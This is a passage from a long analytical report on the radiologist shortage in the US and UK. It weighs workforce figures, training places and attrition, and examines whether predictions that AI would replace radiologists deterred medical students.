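The argument that someone must be accountable is stronger, but it doesn't necessarily require a doctor to read each scan. Under the contract for IDx-DR, the company is accountable for the result. A signature may also make the wrong person accountable. Beger and colleagues ask what should happen when a radiologist signs large numbers of AI-processed reports and the software makes an error the radiologist couldn't reasonably have caught. In the most pessimistic of their three forecasts for 2035, a large remote workforce checks AI output at high volume for little more than a trainee's pay. These workers could be sued over errors but might not catch many of them.

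Requiring a radiologist's signature is easiest to justify for CT and MRI, where nobody has shown that software can handle a whole ordinary scan alone. Researchers could settle whether it is still needed for mammograms and chest X-rays that software rates as clearly normal. They would need to know how many serious errors the signing radiologists correct, how many they introduce by overruling correct results, and how much sooner other patients would get a diagnosis if radiologists stopped reading these images.

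A randomised trial could compare software alone with software plus a radiologist, but it would have to be very large because serious misses are rare. Researchers would need about 550,000 people in each group, ten times as many as in the Swedish trial, to distinguish 3 misses per 10,000 from 4 with the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A cheaper method is to let the software clear images, have radiologists read a random sample of them without knowing the software's result, and follow all the patients for several years. European screening programmes that adopt Vara's software could start doing this now.

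## How large is the shortage, and what explains it apart from AI?

David Lubarsky wants software to clear routine scans because his hospitals, like many others, have too few people to read them. The UK has the best-documented shortage. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that in 2025 the country had 2,313 fewer full-time-equivalent consultants than it needed, a shortfall of 32 per cent, and forecasts that the shortfall will reach 40 per cent by 2030. The United States has no official estimate of its present shortfall, but patients there wait much longer for reports than they did in 2021. In both countries, the work of reading scans has grown faster than the number of radiologists.

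### Four ways to measure a shortage

Unfilled posts show how many radiologists employers are trying to hire, but leave out any post that a hospital needs and can't afford. Pay tends to rise when employers compete for too few radiologists, but also when radiologists do more work. Waiting times are closer to what patients experience, although a patient may be waiting for a scanner or a technologist rather than a radiologist. A shortfall is the gap between the number of radiologists in post and the number somebody has judged necessary, so it depends on who made the judgement and how.

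These measures can point in different directions. A hospital with no money to hire has no vacancies, however long its patients wait.

### The United States

Researchers at Yale counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, an increase of 12 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The population grew too, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

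The number of radiologists per head may not have been flat. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, which belongs to the American College of Radiology, found that the number of radiologists rose by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023. The population grew by only about 5 per cent, which would mean about a tenth more radiologists per head. The Yale team used a federal file of health resources, while Neiman's researchers usually work from Medicare records, which may explain the difference. The count also depends on the definition of a radiologist. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that forecasts the supply of doctors, reports in *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) that 39,980 radiologists were active in 2023, but only 33,776 of them worked in patient care.

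Employers find it hard to hire radiologists. About half of all searches for one in 2023 ended without a hire, according to recruiters' figures in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). The American College of Radiology's job board listed 1,788 openings in May 2023, equal to nearly 5 per cent of the profession, according to Radiology Business' *Attrition is not a primary driver of the current national radiologist workforce*. Some of these openings exist only because radiologists change jobs more often. The share who leave their practice each year rose from 5.3 per cent in 2013 to 8.5 per cent in 2022, according to Radiology Business' *‘Remarkable’: Radiologists’ turnover odds double in short span*. A radiologist who moves between hospitals creates a vacancy without reducing the number of radiologists in the country.

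Mousa puts the average American radiologist's income at $520,000 in 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Prices rose by about 35 per cent over the same decade, so real pay rose by roughly a tenth. In RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change*, Carolyn Meltzer, dean of the University of Southern California's medical school, describes departments raising salaries and trying to recruit their own trainees. But some of the extra pay probably reflects extra work. AuntMinnie's *Attrition isn’t to blame for radiologist shortage in U.S* reported that researchers at NYU Langone Health found the average radiologist's Medicare workload grew by 14 per cent between 2015 and 2019, while it grew by 3 per cent for anaesthetists and fell for surgeons and primary care doctors.

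The clearest sign of change is the time taken to report a scan, which rose by 177 per cent between 2014 and 2024, according to a Neiman analysis of Medicare claims described in AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*. About 92 per cent of that rise came in the last three years. So reports took only about 14 per cent longer in 2021 than in 2014, but nearly three times as long in 2024 as in 2014.

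Long waits show that capacity is too small but not by how much, because even a small shortage of radiologists can cause them. If a department receives 105 scans a day and can read 100, its backlog grows by five scans a day. After 200 days it has 1,000 unread scans, or ten days' work, so a routine scan that radiologists used to report the same day now waits ten days.

### The federal projection of 90 per cent

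HRSA projects that the American supply of radiologists will cover 90 per cent of demand in 2038. Becker's *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038* lists 35 specialties, and 21 of them have a lower figure than radiology, including family medicine (76 per cent), anaesthesiology (83) and pathology (84), the other specialty that Obermeyer and Emanuel expected machine learning to displace.

HRSA's projection assumes that the United States had no shortage of radiologists in 2023, so it can't show how large the shortage is today. To estimate demand, HRSA's modellers divide the nation's use of health care in 2023 by the number of doctors, then apply that ratio to the larger and older population they expect in later years. They set demand in 2023 equal to supply unless they have a usable estimate of the shortfall (HRSA, 2025). They had one for several specialties, including a 10 per cent shortage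 of neurologists and a 28 per cent shortage of vascular surgeons, but they list none for radiology. If the country was 10 per cent short of radiologists that year, the same method would project that supply will meet 81 per cent of demand in 2038 (0.9 × 0.9), instead of 90 per cent.

The figure is also unstable. A year earlier, HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) projected 82 per cent for radiology in 2037. A forecast that changes by eight points between editions is too imprecise to show whether radiologists will be scarce in 2038.

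### The United Kingdom

The British figure of 32 per cent measures the current shortage. The Royal College asked the head of every NHS radiology department for data, and all of them replied. The UK has 4,396 full-time-equivalent consultants in permanent posts and 466 locums, who work on fixed-term contracts. It needs another 2,313, for a total of about 7,175, and the shortage is 32 per cent of that total. To close the gap, the UK would have to employ 48 per cent more consultants than it has now.

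The forecast of a 40 per cent shortfall in 2030 mostly extends recent trends. From 2020 to 2025, complex scans, mainly CT and MRI, grew by an average of 5.9 per cent a year, while the number of consultants grew by 3.9 per cent. If both rates continue for five years, the shortfall will reach about 38 per cent. Starting from 2020 exaggerates the trend somewhat, because the pandemic held down scanning that year, but growth has not slowed since, and complex scans in England rose by 9 per cent in the most recent year.

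The 32 per cent shortfall is measured against the number of consultants needed to do the work within their contracted hours. Radiologists eventually read nearly all the scans, but hospitals pay extra and many patients wait. In 2025, hospitals' own radiologists reported about 62 per cent of CT scans within their contracted hours. Private companies reported another 28 per cent, and hospital staff did the remaining 10 per cent as paid overtime. In England in 2024/25, more than a million examinations missed the 28-day target for a report. Patients also wait for the scans themselves, and in 2025, 22 per cent waited more than six weeks, compared with a target of 1 per cent.

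The Royal College campaigns for more radiologists, so it has an interest in a high figure. The standard also depends partly on how many scans doctors order, and the College itself says that too many of those scans don't help the patient. If one scan in ten were unnecessary and the standard fell in proportion, the shortfall would drop from 32 to about 25 per cent, which is still large. Four-fifths of the department heads knew of patients whose condition had worsened because staff shortages caused delays, and only a fifth said they had enough radiologists for safe care.

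The shortfall also varies widely by region. It is 22 per cent in London and 43 per cent in North East England. In Scotland it ranges from 16 per cent in the south-east to 50 per cent in the north.

### Hiring freezes during a shortage

A recruitment freeze stopped 36 per cent of UK radiology departments from hiring at some point in 2025, according to early results from the same census reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce*. The final figure was 38 per cent, twice as high as in 2024. The freeze applied only to new posts in 18 per cent of departments and to all hiring in 12 per cent, and it had already ended in 7 per cent.

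A hospital may need more radiologists to care for its patients than its budget allows it to hire. Many NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals in England, had so little money that they stopped adding staff. To get their scans read, they paid private companies, paid their own radiologists overtime or hired temporary doctors, known as locums.

Across the UK these stopgaps cost £362 million in 2025, of which £241 million went to private companies. Annual spending has doubled since 2021 and adds up to £1.4 billion over five years, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*. Pay is a weaker sign of scarcity in Britain than in the US because the NHS pays its consultants on national scales, so competition for radiologists shows up in this spending instead.

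A hiring freeze probably only appears to save money. Outsourcing is easier to approve when budgets are tight, even if it costs more per scan, because a trust can stop it at any time, while a permanent consultant may be employed for decades. The Royal College calculates that £362 million would pay the salaries of 3,033 consultants, more than the whole shortfall.

That comparison is too generous, because the UK doesn't have 3,033 spare radiologists. Radiologists already spend time reading the companies' scans, and about three in ten NHS consultants do some of this work on top of their hospital jobs. If the NHS moved the money back into salaries, it would partly be hiring people who already read its scans.

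The UK has too few radiologists for its patients, but some places also have too few funded jobs for them, and some radiologists could have started work sooner. One doctor who passed the final qualifying exams in March 2025 did not find a job until December, and told the College that several posts had been cancelled for lack of funding. Of those who finished training in 2022, 22 per cent were not NHS consultants three years later, although some had gone abroad or joined private reading companies. Freezes were most common in teaching hospitals (48 per cent), where many trainees work and hope to stay.

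### Is the shortage worldwide?

The international evidence consists mainly of headcounts, although articles often describe the shortage as worldwide. The table combines figures that the Royal College collected, the range across the European Union from AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*, and an estimate for Kazakhstan. The Kazakh estimate comes from the 1,909 radiologists recorded for 2024 in *Diagnostic Radiology Services and Occupational Radiation Anxiety in Kazakhstan* and a population of about 20 million.

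| Country | Radiologists per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Sweden | 27 |
| Italy | 23.3 |
| Finland | 16.3 |
| France | 13.1 |
| EU average | 12.7 |
| Spain | 12.1 |
| UK | 10.3 |
| Kazakhstan | about 9.5 |
| Malta | 6.7 |
| Bulgaria | 5.1 |

Sweden has more than five times as many radiologists per head as Bulgaria, one of the poorest countries in the EU. If supply is ample anywhere in Europe, it is probably in Sweden or Italy, but headcounts can't prove this because a country that scans more people needs more radiologists. Even in Sweden, researchers are looking for ways to reduce radiologists' reading workload, as the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening shows.

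Countries also count radiologists differently. The British figure includes trainees, who make up 32 per cent of the workforce. Without them the UK has about 7 radiologists per 100,000 people, which is a fairer comparison with the American 11.5. Kazakhstan counts doctors who specialise in ultrasound separately. If it counted them and other imaging doctors as radiologists, it would have about 22 per 100,000 people instead of 9.5. On the narrower definition, Kazakhstan's supply grew by 22 per cent between 2018 and 2024, so not every middle-income country is falling behind.

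The comparisons by the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, leave out the poorest countries. Radiologists are probably scarcest there, but so are scanners, and adding radiologists would help little where nobody can take the images. It is plausible that the shortage is worldwide, but nobody has properly tested this. The good evidence of a worsening shortage comes from a few rich countries, especially the UK.

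### More scans, and more complicated ones

Radiologists were complaining about rising numbers of scans long before hospitals had AI. In 1970, a year before the first CT scan of a patient, Herb Abrams wrote about a "Manpower Shortage in Radiology". According to the American College of Radiology, he blamed it on "the inexorable increase in the number of radiological examinations" and on doctors' growing reluctance to treat patients without a guarantee that they had missed nothing.

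Imaging use did not keep rising. According to AuntMinnie's *CT bucks trend of flat imaging use rates*, American Medicare patients had 3,873 imaging examinations per 1,000 people in 2003 and 4,422 in 2008, but only 3,410 in 2016, a fall of 23 per cent from 2008. Radiologists themselves had sometimes worried that there were too many of them, so Hinton's remark in 2016 that "we've got plenty of radiologists already" was more reasonable then than it seems now.

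Radiologists' workload can grow even as the number of examinations falls, if each one takes longer to read. Rula (2024), who directs the Neiman Institute, reports that imaging per Medicare patient grew by 13 per cent between 2005 and 2021 when measured in relative value units, which give more weight to complex scans. Over the same period, Medicare's payments to radiologists per patient fell by 29 per cent after inflation, so radiologists who wanted to keep their income had to read more.

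The shift towards complex scans is also visible in the UK, where they rose from 22 per cent of all examinations in 2019 to 28 per cent now. In the United States, about 61.5 million people, nearly one in five, had a total of 93 million CT examinations in 2023, according to *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*.

Ageing raises demand for imaging slowly, although people usually name it first among the causes of the shortage. Americans aged 65 and over account for about 30 per cent of imaging, according to Diagnostic Imaging, and made up 17 per cent of the population in 2022, according to HRSA. They therefore get about twice as much imaging per person as younger Americans. HRSA expects their share of the population to reach 23 per cent by 2050. If nothing else changed, that would raise imaging per person by 5 to 6 per cent in 28 years, whereas complex scans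 in England grew by more than that in one year.

Most of the recent growth must therefore come from doctors ordering more scans for patients of the same age. The clearest example is English emergency departments, where the number of CT scans ordered doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while visits per 100,000 people stayed about the same. These departments now order 34 per cent of all CT scans. The Royal College suspects that doctors sometimes order a scan instead of examining the patient or asking a senior colleague. It also points to new clinical guidelines, which often recommend extra scans without anyone working out who will read them.

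Many of the extra scans are worthwhile. A CT scan can rule out a stroke or a burst appendix within minutes, and a normal result may let a patient go home. Other extra scans probably add little. Rula describes a study of an American emergency department where the use of CT angiography, which images the blood vessels, rose by 67 per cent in patients with headache or dizziness. Radiologists found abnormalities in 71 of 422 such scans in 2017 and in 69 of 662 in 2021. The study covered only one hospital.

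The number of scans may also depend on who orders them. At one hospital, scans ordered by senior doctors were three times as likely to show a severe finding as those ordered by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, though the senior doctors may have seen sicker patients. To avoid that problem, Neiman's researchers compared states with different rules on what these practitioners may do. Emergency visits involved 5.3 per cent more imaging where such practitioners were present, which the researchers estimate adds more than a million studies a year for traditional Medicare. These extra studies add to radiologists' work but are a small share of American imaging.

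In 2014 Congress tried to reduce needless scans by requiring doctors to consult guidelines, through approved software, before ordering a CT or MRI scan for a Medicare patient. Medicare officials estimated that this could save $700 million a year. After repeated delays, they suspended the program indefinitely from 2024 because they could not make it work as Congress had written it.

Faster reading may add to the number of scans as well, but emergency CT was already growing when few hospitals used AI.

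### Too few training places

American radiology residencies offered 1,090 positions in 2010 and 1,449 in 2025, an increase of 33 per cent. Ajay Malhotra, who led the Yale study, said in a press release quoted by AuntMinnie that "almost none of that growth has reached patients". This is partly because training takes at least five years, so the Yale team's count, which ended in 2022, could not reflect any growth in places after 2017. Those who took places in 2025 will start work in 2030 at the earliest.

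Comparing 33 per cent with 12 per cent also mixes new entrants with the whole profession. The extra 359 places a year equal less than 1 per cent of practising radiologists, so even a large expansion of training would enlarge the profession by a tenth only about a decade after the first extra doctors qualify.

Public funding limits the number of training places. Medicare is the main funder of American residencies, and since 1997 Congress has capped the number it pays for at each hospital. According to the American College of Radiology, a hospital may train more doctors than its cap allows if the accrediting body agrees, but it may have to pay for them itself. In December 2020 Congress added 1,000 funded places, the first increase since 1997, to be phased in at 200 a year and shared among all specialties. RSNA reports that funded training positions have stayed roughly flat for 30 years. Radiology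 places could still increase because each hospital decides how to divide its funding among specialties, and some presumably paid for extra places themselves. Many more people apply than either country trains, so a lack of applicants does not explain the limited number of trainees.

In England, trusts have to pay half the cost of each training post and sometimes turn posts down. Elsewhere in the UK, central bodies pay the whole cost. Rigid rules also waste some of the existing posts. New trainees start once a year, so a post whose trainee finishes in October stays empty for ten months. The NHS also funds posts per person, so a part-time trainee takes up a whole post.

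The Royal College wants 10 per cent more training places, and cites economic modelling in which this would close half the shortfall and save £100 million after ten years. The extra trainees alone could not close half the shortfall, which is over 1,100 posts. The UK has 2,137 trainees on programmes that take 5.8 years on average, which implies about 370 new trainees a year, so a single 10 per cent increase would add about 37 a year. The first of them would qualify after nearly six years, and fewer than 200 would qualify within ten. Most of the improvement must come from productivity, which the model assumes will grow by 1.9 per cent a year, or 21 per cent over ten years.

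AI had not produced such gains by 2025. Among departments that used it to help interpret images, 13 per cent said it had reduced their workload, 15 per cent said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change. Some had only just installed their tools, so later results may be better.

### Do radiologists leave too early?

Two American studies seem to disagree about attrition, the share of radiologists who stop practising each year. Neiman's researchers found that it rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Looks at Attrition Rate in Radiology Workforce* (2025). Andrew Rosenkrantz and Ryan Cummings of NYU concluded that attrition "is not a primary driver" of the shortage.

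Rosenkrantz and Cummings found that 13.2 per cent of 23,496 radiologists who had practised continuously from 2015 to 2019 had left practice by early 2024. That is about 3 per cent a year, slightly above Neiman's rate, as you would expect in a group that excluded the newest doctors.

The researchers' findings differ because they made different comparisons. Neiman's team compared radiologists with radiologists in earlier years and found a large increase in departures. Rosenkrantz and Cummings compared them with other health workers over the same years and found that radiologists left less often than average, since 16.4 per cent of all providers had gone. In *Trends in Physician Exit From Fee-for-Service Medicare*, the yearly exit rate for all physicians doubles from 1.8 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2023, so radiologists appear to be part of a general trend. The pandemic explains only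 some of it, because radiologists' attrition had already reached 2 per cent in 2019, according to the American College of Radiology.

Attrition made the American shortage worse, even though the rate was below average. In a profession of about 37,500, the difference between annual attrition of 1.1 and 2.5 per cent is roughly 525 radiologists a year, more than a third of the number who enter training. If attrition had stayed at its 2014 level, the United States would have had about 6 per cent more radiologists by the end of 2022. Rising workload probably mattered more, since the average radiologist's workload grew by 14 per cent between 2015 and 2019 alone.

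Eric Christensen, who led Neiman's study, suggests that radiologists leave because of the pandemic, heavier workloads and loss of control over their practices, but the study itself doesn't show why they leave. The odds of leaving were 37 per cent higher for subspecialists, who concentrate on one area of the body or group of patients, than for generalists. Losing subspecialists can leave a hospital without a particular skill even if its total staffing looks adequate. The number of American radiologists who mainly read children's scans fell from 2,190 in 2016 to 2,032 in 2023, while the total number of radiologists grew.

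In the UK, 3.1 per cent of consultants left the NHS in 2025, and 77 per cent of those who left were under 60. The NHS did not lose all of their work, because some of them went to private companies that read NHS scans. The Royal College expects 972 full-time-equivalent consultants, more than a fifth of the total, to retire by 2030.

Part-time work contributes less to the shortage than its prevalence might suggest. A record 41 per cent of British consultants work part time, but they typically work about 31 hours a week, compared with 42 for full-timers. If all of them went full time, NHS capacity would rise by about 9 per cent, or roughly 400 posts.

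### Projections to 2055

A team at Neiman has also looked further ahead in two studies. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues) estimates the number of radiologists from Medicare records, residency places and attrition by years of practice. *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Drake and colleagues) estimates the use of imaging from insurance claims and census forecasts.

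HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* (2025) reports that the number of radiologists will rise by 25.7 per cent, from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055, if residency places stop growing after 2024, and by 40.3 per cent if they keep growing. It also reports that imaging will grow by 16.9 to 26.9 per cent, depending on the type of scan, if people of each age go on having as many scans as now. Population growth accounts for 73 to 88 per cent of that increase and ageing for the rest.

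Supply and demand would therefore grow at about the same rate, and the researchers conclude that the present shortage will persist. Like HRSA, they didn't measure its size. Small changes in attrition matter over such a long period. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the workforce would grow by 29.2 per cent if attrition returned to its pre-pandemic level, but by 20.9 per cent if it stayed at the later level.

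The use of imaging is much harder to predict. If recent trends in scans per person continued only until 2030, the change in use by 2055 would range from a 5.6 per cent fall to a 45.2 per cent rise, depending on the type of scan. A few years of change in what doctors order can affect demand more than three decades of population ageing, as the American fall in imaging after 2008 also suggests.

Many radiologists didn't believe the projections. Ben White, a neuroradiologist in Texas, called forecasting 30 years ahead "a fool's errand" and said earlier predictions about radiology had been comically wrong, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*. He thought AI would probably have some effect and other health workers would probably keep taking over more of the reading. Ned Holman, a radiologist in Alaska, said medical schools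 and hospitals should be cautious about expanding training.

Christensen called the criticism fair and agreed that "a lot can change in 30 years". He defended the studies as a way to show how much attrition, training places and the use of imaging each matter, whatever happens with AI. The studies do this well, and they show that more training places would make a larger difference than a return to the old rate of attrition. They are weak evidence about how many radiologists the United States will need in 2055.

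## Did the predictions keep doctors out of radiology?

The predictions probably kept some students out of radiology, but that hardly reduced the number of radiologists, because other students took their places. Between 2018 and 2025, American programs offered 9,254 diagnostic radiology places in the Match, the yearly process that assigns medical graduates to specialist training. The Match left 105 of them (1.1 per cent) unfilled, and a second round probably filled most of those. If the programs had followed Hinton's advice and admitted nobody, the United States would now have about 12 per cent fewer radiologists.

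### What students said

In March 2018, about a year and a half after Hinton's remark, Bo Gong of the University of British Columbia and colleagues sent an online survey to students at every medical school in Canada. Of the 322 who answered, 70 named radiology as their first choice of specialty. The team then asked them to rank radiology again as if AI were not a consideration, and 84 put it first, according to Ridley, in *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* That is an increase of 20 per cent.

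Most of the students who liked radiology didn't share Hinton's view. Among those with radiology in their top three, 29 per cent thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68 per cent thought it would reduce demand for radiologists. The students were mainly worried about finding a job.

Reeder and Lee (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology*, repeated the exercise with 463 students at 32 American schools in early 2020. They found that 17.7 per cent ranked radiology first, and 21.4 per cent would have done so without the influence of AI. Ridley, in *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology*, described this as one in six American medical students deciding against the specialty. The percentages imply that 99 students would have put radiology first and 82 did, so the one in six refers to 17 of those 99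 students, or less than 4 per cent of everyone who answered.

The British results sound worse. In a survey led by Cherry Sit of Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London, about half the students said that AI made them less likely to consider radiology. In *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, the team speculated that the cause was prominent people from outside the field predicting the rapid demise of radiologists. This explanation closely fits the charge against Hinton.

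Ten years after his remark, some students are still worried. RT Medical describes a 2026 survey of 401 Canadian medical students and residents, published in Academic Radiology. Among those interested in radiology, 33 per cent said AI discouraged them, 13 per cent said it encouraged them and 33 per cent said it had no influence. RT Medical also says that 91 per cent of interested respondents reported some influence, which contradicts the share reporting none unless the two figures come from different questions. Only 2.5 per cent of all respondents called AI "extremely influential" in their choice of specialty.

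The 2026 survey also found that students who expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists were 50 per cent less likely to be interested in the specialty. RT Medical takes this to mean that the belief affects students' career choices. Lack of interest could also lead to the belief, since students who never wanted to be radiologists have little reason to question what they hear about the job's prospects.

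### Why intentions are weak evidence

Students who care about radiology are more likely to answer a survey about it. In Reeder and Lee's survey, 17.7 per cent ranked it first even with AI in mind. In the 2026 Match, only about 5 per cent of final-year students at American MD-granting schools (1,050 of 20,934) ranked any program of the usual kind, in which radiology starts after a year as an intern. Another American survey drew its 150 or so respondents from radiology interest groups, and nearly half said AI had made them less enthusiastic, as Ridley reported in *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?*

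The questions also influence the answers. A student who has to rank radiology twice, with AI and then without it, can guess that the researchers expect a difference, and changing a ranking is far easier than giving up a career.

Students also change their minds for many other reasons. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* (Brandes, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey emailed to 360 medical students in São Paulo in February 2019, to which 101 replied. Of the 26 who had ever considered radiology, 18 had dropped the idea, 11 of them because of AI. But the researchers cite evidence that up to 70 per cent of medical students change their preferred specialty before they finish. They also noted that 12 radiology places at one São Paulo medical school drew a long list of candidates in 2019, as they had in 2015.

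Even an accurate survey of intentions would measure only how many people want to train in radiology. The number who do train also depends on how many training places there are, and on whether other people want the places of students who turn away.

### Interest was lowest before Hinton spoke

American students had been losing interest in radiology for about a decade, according to a 2017 survey, *Resident Physicians' Perceptions of Diagnostic Radiology and the Declining Interest*. The low point came around 2015, a year before Hinton's remark. Applications then rose by 39 per cent between the 2015 and 2018 Matches, according to *Growing Student Interest in Radiology Amidst AI Fears*.

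Figures from ERAS, the electronic service students use to apply, show the same recovery. A student forum copied them in *Trends in radiology applications over time*. Diagnostic radiology had 1,644 applicants in the 2016 Match, 1,892 in 2017 and 1,978 in 2018. Most applicants for the 2017 Match had already applied when Hinton spoke, so 2018 was the first year he could have deterred many people. Futela, Malhotra and colleagues found in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* that competition for places rose sharply between 2016 and 2018. RT Medical's statement that applications dipped right after IBM promoted its Watson software to radiologists in late 2015 is therefore wrong, or at least dates the dip three years too early.

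The number of applicants later fell to 1,841 in 2019 and 1,788 in 2020, a drop of 10 per cent in two years, and the number from American MD-granting schools fell by 13 per cent. The Canadian and American surveys date from the same period, so this drop is the best evidence that fear of AI changed what students did. But interest surged over the next three years, when many of the students whom Reeder and Lee surveyed in 2020 applied. The number of applicants reached 2,409 in 2023, the most competitive year since 2001, according to Radiology Business' *More applications, fewer interviews*.

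### How many places stayed empty

The table shows diagnostic radiology places in the Match. The figures up to 2021 come from APDR, the association of American radiology program directors. The later ones come from the NRMP, which runs the Match, as listed by AuntMinnie (2026) and in the NRMP's *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026).

| Match | Places offered | Unfilled | Filled |
|---|---|---|---|
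| 2018 | 1,099 | 10 | 1,089 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 18 | 1,099 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 35 | 1,111 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 17 | 1,122 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 1 | 1,154 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 0 | 1,176 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 4 | 1,182 |
| 2025 | 1,236 | 20 | 1,216 |
| 2026 | 1,268 | 30 | 1,238 |

Programs filled more places each year than the year before. That includes 2020, when students were least interested and the most places stayed empty.

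Sources differ slightly on these numbers. APDR gives 1,230 places for 2025, but the Match's figures for that year add up to 1,236. Counted the same way in both years, all radiology places, including interventional ones, rose by between 4 and 5 per cent from 2025 to 2026. The published totals give a rise of only 2 per cent, from 1,451 in Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) to 1,478 in Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026), because the first includes places for doctors who have already done some specialist training and the second leaves them out.

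The number of unfilled places is also an upper limit on radiology's losses in the Match, because programs offer those places again in a second round later the same week. In 2026, programs in all specialties offered 2,851 places in that round, and 219 of them, or one in 13, were still empty at the end. If radiology programs had filled the same share every year, about eight of their 105 unfilled places from 2018 to 2025 would have stayed empty. The radiologist Francis Deng, a former board member of the NRMP, told Radiology Business that the few programs with empty places in 2025 probably had no trouble filling them.

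Counting places can't show whether AI drove away the best students. The share of applicants from American MD-granting schools, whom programs usually prefer, rose from 56.3 to 59.2 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to Futela and colleagues. By that rough measure, the applicants didn't get worse. The Canadian team found that students who felt confident in their understanding of AI were less anxious about it, which suggests that radiology was not losing its most technically minded recruits.

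### Two calculations

Even if fear of AI caused all 105 empty places, only the 80 from the Matches of 2018 to 2021 could have left the United States with fewer trained radiologists by mid-2026. A student matched in 2018 finished residency in June 2023 and, after the usual fellowship, started work in 2024.

80 ÷ 37,482 practising radiologists = 0.2 per cent

All 105 places would come to 0.3 per cent. Both figures are too high because they leave out the second round and are based on the assumption that every program would have filled every place if nobody had feared AI. Programs in other specialties leave places empty as well. By comparison, the rise in attrition since 2014 removes about 525 radiologists a year.

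The predictions also came too late to explain most of the slowdown in American reporting, which happened between 2021 and 2024. By the end of 2024, only two classes whose applicants Hinton could have deterred had finished their residencies, and those classes had 28 unfilled places in total.

The other calculation concerns what he recommended. If American programs had stopped admitting people from the 2018 Match onwards, the four classes that had finished by mid-2026 would not exist. Programs filled 4,421 of the 4,501 places in those classes.

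4,421 ÷ 37,482 = 11.8 per cent

Some of those trainees will have dropped out or chosen not to practise, and older radiologists might have put off retirement if no young ones were coming. Even so, a country that already struggles to report its scans would have had about one-ninth fewer radiologists. Following the advice would have done more than 50 times as much damage as the fear did, and the gap would have grown by about 1,150 people a year from 2027.

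Hinton's forecast could also have discouraged hospitals from adding training places. Diagnostic radiology places grew by only 12 per cent between 2018 and 2025, and a hospital manager who believed that software would soon read the scans had a reason not to pay for more. How much this mattered is unknown. Limits on public funding are a simpler explanation for the slow growth. Programs expanded faster once the shortage was obvious, by about 4 per cent in 2025. Deng thinks they did so because they saw the shortage and had enough scans to teach more people.

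### When fear can cut the number of radiologists

Suppose a country has 100 training places and 160 suitable applicants. If fear of AI drives 40 of them away, the remaining 120 can still fill every place, so the country trains as many radiologists as before, though it has fewer applicants to choose from. If it had started with only 110 applicants, losing 40 would leave at least 30 places empty.

The UK is far from that point. In 2025 doctors made 4,011 applications for 356 radiology training posts, more than 11 for each. Doctors can apply to several specialties at once, so many of these applicants would have preferred something else. But even with half as many applications, matching the half of Sit's students who said AI put them off, there would have been more than five for each post.

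In 2023, American emergency medicine programs filled only 82 per cent of their training places in the main round, leaving 554 empty, while diagnostic radiology filled every one. NRMP (2026) links the decline to the pandemic. By 2025 emergency medicine was filling 98 per cent of its places again. A specialty can therefore lose its appeal and regain it within a few years, but later recruitment does not fill the gaps in an earlier class.

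Fear of AI could matter more where no national body fixes the number of training places. In Germany, doctors apply directly to hospitals for specialist training, so a hospital that can't fill a vacancy trains one radiologist fewer. *Counting coins in the dark* (Seng, Breit and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,184 students at 21 universities in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in January 2024. Most said they would not go into radiology, and their reasons included too little contact with patients as well as AI, according to *How Can We Attract More Medical Students to Radiology?* (McKee, 2024). That majority means little by itself, because most students reject any given specialty. The survey measured attitudes at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether hospitals later had trouble finding trainees.

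### The fall in applicants since 2023

American interest in radiology is falling again. Diagnostic programs had 15.5 per cent fewer applicants for the 2026 Match than for the 2023 Match, according to APDR. The association gives two totals for 2026, 2,072 and 2,032, and the lower one fits that percentage better. Both totals are still well above those for 2019 to 2021.

The average program received 33 per cent fewer applications in 2026 than in 2023, but this figure exaggerates the fall in applicants. Applications dropped mainly because each applicant now applies to fewer programs. Since 2023 applicants have been able to mark a limited number of programs as their favourites, so they have less reason to apply widely.

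Only a small part of the fall in radiology applicants reflects a decline across all specialties. APDR reports that applicants to all specialties fell by 6 per cent from their peak in 2025, but the total has fallen by only 2 per cent since 2023. The number from American MD-granting schools, which supply more than half of radiology's applicants, fell by 8 per cent. If radiology's applicants from each group had fallen only as fast as the group itself, radiology would have lost roughly 3 or 4 per cent of its applicants, about a quarter of the actual fall. The NRMP's count suggests that the general decline explains even less. It includes only people who submitted a list of programs they would accept, and across all specialties their number has grown by several thousand since 2022.

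Deng offers two explanations for the rest. One is that radiology had become too hard to get into. He estimates applicants' success rate by dividing all matches to radiology programs by the number of people who ranked the usual kind of diagnostic program, which starts after the intern year. The table applies the same method to the NRMP's 2026 results.

| Match | Applicants who ranked these programs | Matched to any radiology program | Estimated success rate |
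|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,014 | 1,354 | 67% |
| 2024 | 1,880 | 1,372 | 73% |
| 2025 | 1,759 | 1,425 | 81% |
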